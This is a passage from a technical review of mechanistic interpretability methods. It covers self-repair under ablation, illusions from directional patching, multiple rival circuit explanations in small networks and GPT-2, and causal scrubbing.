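Two controls suggest that the method finds heads linked to the Name Movers in particular. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads from similar layers, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUC was only 0.40. When they held the LayerNorm divisors at their normal values, the AUC rose to 0.98, so the method is not just detecting the rescaling effect.

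They also tested whether the heads compensate for the removal. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Doing the same with the method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, and with eight random heads by an average of 0.27.

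The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In tests on other groups of IOI and repetition heads in GPT-2 small, scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires a researcher to name the primary components first, so it can only complete a circuit that is already partly known.

### Repair or standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent "self-repair" is the weakening of an opposition already present in the intact model. A component that suppresses a signal will suppress it less when the signal gets weaker, and researchers using ablation record the difference as repair. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that components stay inactive until something fails.

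A single ablation cannot separate this from a backup that switches on, because it measures the response at only one strength. Ahmad and colleagues vary the strength. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact, and ask a model to judge them. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the verdict. The dose λ is 1 when such a neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has its value on the other statement, and 0 halfway between. They find that the contribution E of a later component to the right verdict approximately follows a straight line:

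E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the dosed neuron, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to that neuron. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. At the normal dose of 1, it contributes −1.06, so it opposes the verdict. At dose 0, it contributes −0.33. This increase of 0.73 looks like repair, although no new component has switched on. At dose −1, it contributes +0.40.

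Across four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses left out of the fit. However, those doses lay between the fitted ones, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better. The results show that the response is gradual, but not that it is exactly linear.

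Ahmad and colleagues also dosed two of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small and studied ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest, −0.89, belonged to a Negative Name Mover and was seven times the next steepest. Earlier researchers had found that this head suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the Name Movers are weak. This supports the standing-opposition account for that head.

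The case is weaker for the Backup Name Movers, five of which were among the seven heads. A negative slope means a head contributes more as the Name Movers' signal weakens, which we would also expect from a backup that responds gradually. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the backups as a group already favoured the right name before any ablation, so "opposition" describes them poorly. Ahmad and colleagues' results are better evidence against a sudden switch than against the existence of backups. On either account, ablation understates what the Name Movers normally do.

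Researchers also have little control over the dose in an ordinary ablation. Mean ablation of the two Name Movers gives an average dose of about 0, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs for one of them and 8% for the other.

### Disagreement without any repair

Patching and ablation can give conflicting results about a component even if nothing else in the network reacts. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a model that just adds up its components' contributions. In the smallest example, each of two components contributes 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the totals are 2 and −1. The sign of the total is the model's decision.

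| Change to the run on B | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Negative |
| Patch component 1 from A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Positive |
| Delete component 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Negative |

The same happens with component 2, so patching makes each component look decisive and deletion makes each look dispensable. Patching measures the difference between a component's values on the two inputs, here 1.5, while deletion measures only the size of its value on one input, here 0.5, so either result can be large when the other is small.

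A researcher who saw these results in a language model might conclude that self-repair had hidden the deletion's effect. To show that repair happened, the researcher has to measure a change in the other components, as McGrath and colleagues did.

### A direction the network does not normally use

The opposite error is to find an effect that the component does not normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output y:

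h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and only the third neuron carries the signal between them. The first neuron varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1, where the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from x = 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). We patch only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which gives equal weight to the first two neurons. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so we add (2, 2, 0) to the first run's hidden values and get (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5.

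| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

This works for every pair of inputs, so v would have an IIA of 100%. The direction v combines h₁, which varies across inputs, with h₂, which influences the output. Patching along v sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every real input.

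MLP layers can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. So at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity, like h₁, affect nothing later in the network.

To see whether this happens in practice, Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI task, where the S-Inhibition Heads pass information about the order of the names to the Name Movers. They used DAS to look for a direction carrying this information in two places between the two groups of heads: the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

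| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on the part that cannot reach the rest of the network, although patching that part alone did nothing. The three-neuron network showed the same pattern. Overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the direction's effect, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect.

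The residual-stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect without its unread part, and it was close to the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names. The residual stream is also a safer place to look, because everything that earlier layers have written at that position passes through it. However, "unread" has a weaker meaning here, because Makelov and colleagues defined the unread part as the part that three Name Movers do not use when computing their queries. Other components may still read it.

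They found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. Patching along one of these directions could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", while patching the whole MLP barely affected its choice between Rome and Paris. They also showed that ROME, a method for editing facts by changing an MLP's weights, is approximately equivalent to this kind of intervention. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

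### The dispute over whether the effect is an illusion

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had earlier used DAS on Alpaca, disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues' own toy example gives this view some support, because the distinction between real and illusory directions depends on the coordinates we choose.

We can see this by splitting the hidden values (x, 0, x) into the part along v and the remainder. The part along v is (x/2, x/2, 0), which produces an output of x. The remainder is (x/2, −x/2, x), which produces −x + x = 0. In these coordinates v carries the entire signal. The third neuron, which seemed to carry it, becomes a mixture of a direction that varies without affecting the output and one that can affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example are artificial,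 but answer that in a transformer the same change of coordinates would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Another defence is that the MLP might represent the order of the names twice, in two directions with opposite effects. Patching the whole MLP would then have no effect because the two cancel, and patching one direction would reveal a signal that is normally there. Makelov and colleagues agree that this is possible. But they expect to find directions like the patched one in every MLP between two components that communicate, and they think it implausible that all of these MLPs contain signals that cancel out.

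Much of the disagreement depends on what researchers claim about the direction. The 46.7% effect is good evidence that the direction can influence the model's answer, but poor evidence that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names, because patching the whole MLP did not reproduce the effect.

### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

Patching along v produces a combination of activations that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues found in 2025 that common interventions often do this, and they distinguished harmless departures from harmful ones. A departure is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later computations, like a change to h₁ alone, and harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on real inputs, like setting h₂ to 2. They did not resolve how to tell the two apart in a trained network.

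Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested several possible detectors by adding hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. A typical planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the test set. The unit outputs 0 on all these prompts, so the model's behaviour doesn't change, but an intervention that pushes u·x above b activates it. The researchers could then switch the planted units off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

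The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". The table shows how well three detectors identified interventions that gave the intended answer only because of a planted pathway. The scores are AUCs, and each range covers all four models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their normal range | Only the combination is abnormal |
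|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Force later neurons back into their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| First move later activations towards normal combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance, the obvious measure, was often worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways allowed small, normal-looking changes to change the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger ones. The second detector instead limits each neuron in the later layers to its range on normal prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears.

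The high scores in the middle column come from an easier test, because these pathways were designed to be visible to a check of neurons' ranges. In one version, the detector nearly repeats the operation that defines the right answer. The last column is a harder test because each neuron stayed within its normal range, and no detector was reliable there on every model and task.

DAS was very likely to find the planted pathways when they were easier to use than the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the normal signal is strong, the share was at most 7%. Adding a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from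 94–98% to 87–89%. They did not try the penalty on the larger models.

In unmodified models, the second detector flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including those found with DAS. This suggests that the more visible kind of pathway rarely explains successful patches on these tasks. But the detector would have missed almost all pathways of the less visible kind, since it caught at most 2.6% of those Liu and Chen planted. Liu and Chen also intervened only on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues considered less prone to the problem than MLP neurons.

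One group of results did look suspicious. When Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, it still found some successful interventions in Qwen2.5-7B. On verb agreement, when they excluded only a few directions, the detector flagged about 30% of these successful interventions. Without a planted pathway to switch off, they could not confirm that the model had used the wrong mechanism.

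### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Learned directions can also exaggerate an effect that the network really produces. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the residual-stream direction scored 140.7%, although patching the entire stream, which contains that direction, scored 123.6%. Such results are common. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that the median score of DAS on CausalGym, a benchmark for comparing intervention methods, is two to three times that of patching the whole state.

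They explain the excess with a two-dimensional example. Suppose that changing the input moves the state by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Suppose we instead patch only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1), at 22.5 degrees. This moves the state by (0.854, 0.354) and the output by 1.207. The unpatched part of the change, (0.146, −0.354), would have moved the output by −0.207.

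Patching the direction does better than patching the whole state because it moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes, not because it isolates the variable more cleanly. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, patching the whole state has no effect, while patching a direction at 45 degrees changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest would move the output back. If θ is the angle between the change in the state and the direction that the output depends on, and this direction is the same for all inputs, then the largest possible ratio is

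½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees.

How close a learned direction comes to this maximum depends on how it was trained. The usual DAS objective rewards a higher probability for the desired answer, so it generally keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch matches the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this objective with one that targets exactly the effect of changing the input.

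They tested both objectives across fourteen models, using the final state before the output, where patching the whole state is equivalent to replacing the input. On almost all tasks, the usual objective produced a larger effect than patching the whole state. On one set of movie-review sentences, its effect was between 2.0 and 4.8 times as large in six small models. Switching to the alternative objective removed most of this excess and changed nothing else, so most of the excess must come from the usual objective and not from the network.

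At most of the sites tested earlier in the network, the usual objective also scored higher than patching the whole state. At some of these sites, patching the whole state had no significant effect. These cases are more serious than a score that is merely too high, because a researcher could conclude that the network uses a variable at a place where it doesn't.

IIA can hide an inflated effect because it measures only whether the answer changes. If patching the whole state already produces the intended answer, patching a direction with three times the effect gives the same IIA. Researchers can look for inflation by comparing the direction's effect on the logits with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. This comparison takes little compute because it requires no training, but it would miss a genuine signal if another signal at the same site cancelled it.

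A direction can be right even if its score is inflated. Makelov and colleagues trained their residual-stream direction with an objective that rewards larger effects, so it is unsurprising that it scored higher than the whole stream, and the extra 17 percentage points are not evidence for it. The evidence is that the direction is similar to what the Name Movers read, and that its score fell little when the part they don't read was removed.

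## Different explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can pass all the tests in the previous sections. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, discuss this problem using the statistical concept of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. By analogy, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria researchers use.

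### When two explanations conflict

Two explanations can differ without conflicting, for example when one describes the goal of a computation and the other describes its steps. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but differ in the algorithm or in where the network runs it. The left-first and right-first algorithms for adding three numbers are incompatible in this sense.

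Two algorithms can also be written differently and still be equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its test for equivalence doesn't require anyone to state the interpretation. The researchers make variants of two models by altering components outside the relevant circuit, then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score of 1 means that this comparison cannot distinguish the two models.

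They tried it on networks built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs they built into the networks sort the list, and two count duplicates. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the IOI task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. However, for these pretrained models the test depends on someone having already identified the circuit correctly, because otherwise the variants may not share the original's mechanism.

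### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network's behaviour. Researchers can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI, or they can propose an algorithm and search for activations that correspond to its variables, as in DAS. Méloux and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a unique explanation by using networks small enough to list the candidates.

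Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those with perfect accuracy. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer, looking for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations.

A smaller invented network shows how one neuron can match several gates. Its inputs A and B are 0 or 1, and it answers "true" if the output is above 0.5:

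h₁ = A + B

h₂ = max(0, A + B − 0.5)

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If we count h₁ as true from 1 upwards and h₂ as true only at 1.5, then h₁ means "A or B", h₂ means "A and B", and the network computes "h₁ and not h₂". But we can also count h₁ as true only at 2 and h₂ as true from 0.5 upwards. Then h₁ means "A and B", h₂ means "A or B", and the network computes "h₂ and not h₁", which also fits every row of the table.

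An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings of h₁. Suppose we run the network on two 0s but give h₁ the value 2, which it has when both inputs are 1. The output is 6, so the network answers "true". We would expect this answer if h₁ means "A or B", but "false" under the other reading. Matching activations on ordinary inputs is therefore a weaker criterion than IIA.

More than one explanation of the XOR network achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and both reached 100%. Together, the two formulas fitted the network in 159 ways. The circuit-first strategy gave 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

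The search behind these totals did not require circuits to be minimal, so it counted two circuits separately even if they differed only by an idle connection. But it also missed any interpretation that spreads a gate over several neurons, because it allowed each gate only one.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

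Spare capacity is probably one reason so many explanations pass the same tests. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. A language model has far more neurons but also far more to do with them, and we can't tell from these results which effect is larger. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers, only three neurons wide, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

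### Many circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for several that work. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 with a method that learns which edges to keep, then ran the method again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each scored the right name above the wrong one on every sentence after the researchers set all edges outside it to zero. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of twenty circuits found this way, 11 appeared in all twenty.

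Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for IOI that are all active in normal use, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Two of their results fit this conclusion poorly. First, the 11 edges that the circuits share gave the right answer more than 90% of the time on their own, so the circuits may contain the same small mechanism and differ only in less important edges. Second, removing either of the first two circuits cut accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. An independent second mechanism should have kept the model working, unless the remaining connections interfered with it.

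They also reduced the core to three edges, which connect the input to the first MLP, that MLP to one attention head in layer 10, and that head to the output. This circuit was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

The three-edge circuit probably performs the task differently from the model. Wang and colleagues classed its attention head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The circuit keeps only the connection that supplies the head's values. With its queries and keys cut off from the input, the head would attend equally to every position, so it would lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, which is enough to favour "Mary". In the intact model, the same head attends to "Mary" and lowers her score. A circuit can therefore be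 sufficient for a task because of how the ablation changed its behaviour.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative explanations among individual neurons. He used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the full question's answer ("Scar"). He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

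Two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, counting only questions on which the full group changed the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern is plausible because almost any intervention will change an answer that is nearly tied. Some of the apparent redundancy therefore reflects narrow leads rather than duplicate mechanisms.

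### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that they often do not. The team used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, all for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The task stayed the same, but the tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four.

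In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare tokens had more edges than those for common ones, which made them look specialised. But in the largest model, rerunning the search on the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 36.6%, compared with 38.5% for repeated runs on a single band, where overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

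To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers added edges found in only one band's circuits to a core shared by all bands. These edges improved performance on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. In every model but the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, and when the researchers swapped residual-stream activations between bands, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time.

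A test that never finds a difference would give the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt or look it up in a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that in six models copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLPs. In these models, edges specific to one route did not help on the other. This is good evidence that the transfer test can detect separate mechanisms, although two mechanisms in a pretrained model are unlikely to be so cleanly divided.

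Circuits may vary because the search is unstable, because several subgraphs capture the same computation, or because the model has duplicate pathways. The paper's results support the first two explanations but don't establish the third.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also used transfer but changed the prompts more drastically. They made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI sentences or by asking about a different item in a list. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. Of 136 pairs, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

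They take these failures, especially the 7 pairs, as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within what people consider one task. The clearest pattern came from prompts with a list of which item is in which box, followed by a question about the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit extracted from questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits the swap experiments by Li and colleagues, in which retrieval by position worked mainly near the ends of a list.

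The two studies are compatible on this point, because replacing common words with rare ones changes the task less than adding a person or moving the relevant item. They differ more on one-way transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits for a model the same number of edges, so size can't explain the one-way transfer in their 86 pairs. They suggest that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. But they counted any loss beyond sampling noise as a failure, so some of these differences may be small.

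A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score when it combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition, the same as an addition-only circuit's, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for a boxes-only circuit. The single-task circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the single-task circuits. If someone had treated the mixture as a single task, the circuit's high faithfulness would have seemed to support a single mechanism.

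Successful transfer is not conclusive either, because a circuit may transfer between conditions by providing general support that both of them need. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered Qwen3-0.6B's confidence in the capitals of countries, and the effect was nearly as strong on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular country.

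The size of the units in a circuit also affects which explanation a researcher finds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, because circuits for different tasks contain largely the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. A researcher comparing two prompts could therefore find one circuit when using whole components and two when using neurons.

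### When analysts make different choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about a model. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document those systems' general logic. Mahale varied seven choices in circuit discovery for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, including the type of ablation and the metric, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

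A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour is mainly in early layers and involves many components. The next most common (28%) was that it is in late layers and involves few components. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%.

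Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. The statements differed in 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes, so discovery methods do find something about the model. But while statements from discovered circuits agreed more often than those from random circuits up to 200 edges, they agreed less often from 500 to 2,000 edges. Random circuits that large touch nearly every component, so they almost always lead to the same statement.

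Mahale disputes that these circuits are one mechanism in different forms. He checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right. Pairs agreed on 60% of sentences, but that is barely more than their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. About a third of the usable combinations produced circuits with ten edges, and the least accurate circuits were right about 51% of the time. Circuits that are close to guessing will give uncorrelated answers whatever mechanism they come from. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. This result is harder to dismiss, although it depends on a small number of errors.

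Correcting for chance also weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. They report that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, but two unrelated circuits that are each 90% accurate would agree in this way 82% of the time. Their transfer and swap results don't have this problem.

Much of the disagreement comes from which circuits each study included. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that reproduced most of the model's performance, all found by one method with one threshold per model. Mahale included any circuit that a defensible procedure returned, even if it barely did the task. It is quite possible that good circuits for a task capture much the same computation and that analysts following published practice often don't find a good circuit. Mahale tested only one model and one task. He has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not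 yet run it.

### What to do about rival explanations

One response is to accept several explanations as long as they are useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues note a similar argument in the dispute over interpretability illusions, where Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended directions found by DAS partly because those directions still let researchers predict and control the model.

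This is reasonable when the use is clear and someone has tested the explanation for that use. It is riskier when people rely on an explanation in new situations, because explanations that agree on the test inputs can disagree elsewhere, as the two rules for IOI do. An auditor would also examine different layers of the model depending on which of Mahale's two most common statements they followed.

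Another response is to make the criteria stricter. One option is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. A very small circuit can also mislead. The three-edge IOI circuit, for example, probably gets its answers in a way that GPT-2 does not. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in combining several kinds of test and in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a causal justification for anything it leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This removes much of the noise from the search, but it can't rule out a different explanation of the edges that remain.

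A third proposal is to state the assumptions under which only one explanation would be left. For DAS, one such assumption is that the network encodes the variable linearly, since Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows how little a perfect IIA means without some limit on the map. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want every paper that makes a causal claim about a mechanism to do this, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Their protocol has five requirements:

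1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions fail.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu had two people code 30 interpretability papers, and neither found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of them. Depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved, between 19 and 26 papers used a score such as faithfulness to support causal claims without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so.

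The audit is weak evidence for how common the problem is. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue, so they would have missed a dedicated section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa was 0.26), and Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately instead of sampling them at random. In a smaller audit, a single coder searched the main texts of ten papers and found no dedicated section either, but six of the ten discussed their assumptions to some extent.

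Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections would turn into boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to check that the assumptions are substantive. In their example, the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues would have had to state the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching activates no parallel pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested something close to the first assumption with their completeness search and reported that the circuit failed. Under the protocol, they would also have had to explain what this failure means for the claim that these 26 heads perform the task.

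## Causal scrubbing, axioms and statistical tests of circuits

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Researchers can also state the interpretation itself precisely enough to derive tests from it, so that a failed test is evidence against a specific claim about the network.

### Causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues observe that a hypothesis about a network implies that some inputs are interchangeable. If an activation records only whether a number is greater than 3, we can replace its value on 5 with its value on 8 without changing the network's behaviour.

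The researcher draws one graph of the network's components and another of the proposed computation, then lists which nodes correspond. Unlike an alignment map, this list doesn't specify how an activation encodes a value.

In a version of their example, a network receives three numbers and must answer "true" if x₁ or x₂ is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether x₁ is greater than 3, component B does the same for x₂, component D answers "true" if either check succeeds, and component C and the number x₃ play no role. One run of causal scrubbing works as follows.

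1. Pick a random reference input, say (5, 2, 7), for which the right answer is "true".
2. Start at D, which should be "true" on the reference. Pick another random input with this property, say (1, 8, 0). On this input, A should be "false" and B should be "true".
3. For A, pick an input where x₁ is at most 3, say (2, 9, 4), and use its x₁. If A also receives x₂ and x₃, take them from an unrelated input, say (7, 7, 1). A therefore runs on (2, 7, 1).
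4. Do the same for B, using an input where x₂ is greater than 3.
5. Run C on an unrelated input.
6. Compute D from these activations and compare its answer with the right answer for the reference.

If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as before, even though none of the numbers it received came from the reference input. The researcher averages the performance over many runs and sets the scale so that 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance after randomly shuffling the right answers.

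Suppose the numbers are random digits, the network is always right, and someone proposes that only A matters. Scrubbing now gives B an unrelated input. When x₁ is greater than 3, which happens 60% of the time, the answer is still right. Otherwise, the answer depends on the unrelated x₂ and is right 52% of the time, so overall accuracy is 80.8%. Shuffled answers would give 73.1%, because most answers are "true". The false hypothesis therefore recovers (80.8 − 73.1) / (100 − 73.1), or about 29%.

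Chan and colleagues tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They proposed that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks the nesting. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when they added details of how the first two heads work, 84% when they instead added details of the third, and 72% when they added both. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, and the full version combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

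They also studied induction in a two-layer language model. Induction means completing a sequence such as "A B … A" with "B". Their simplest hypothesis recovered 35%. It recovered 86% after they added more pathways, for example by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

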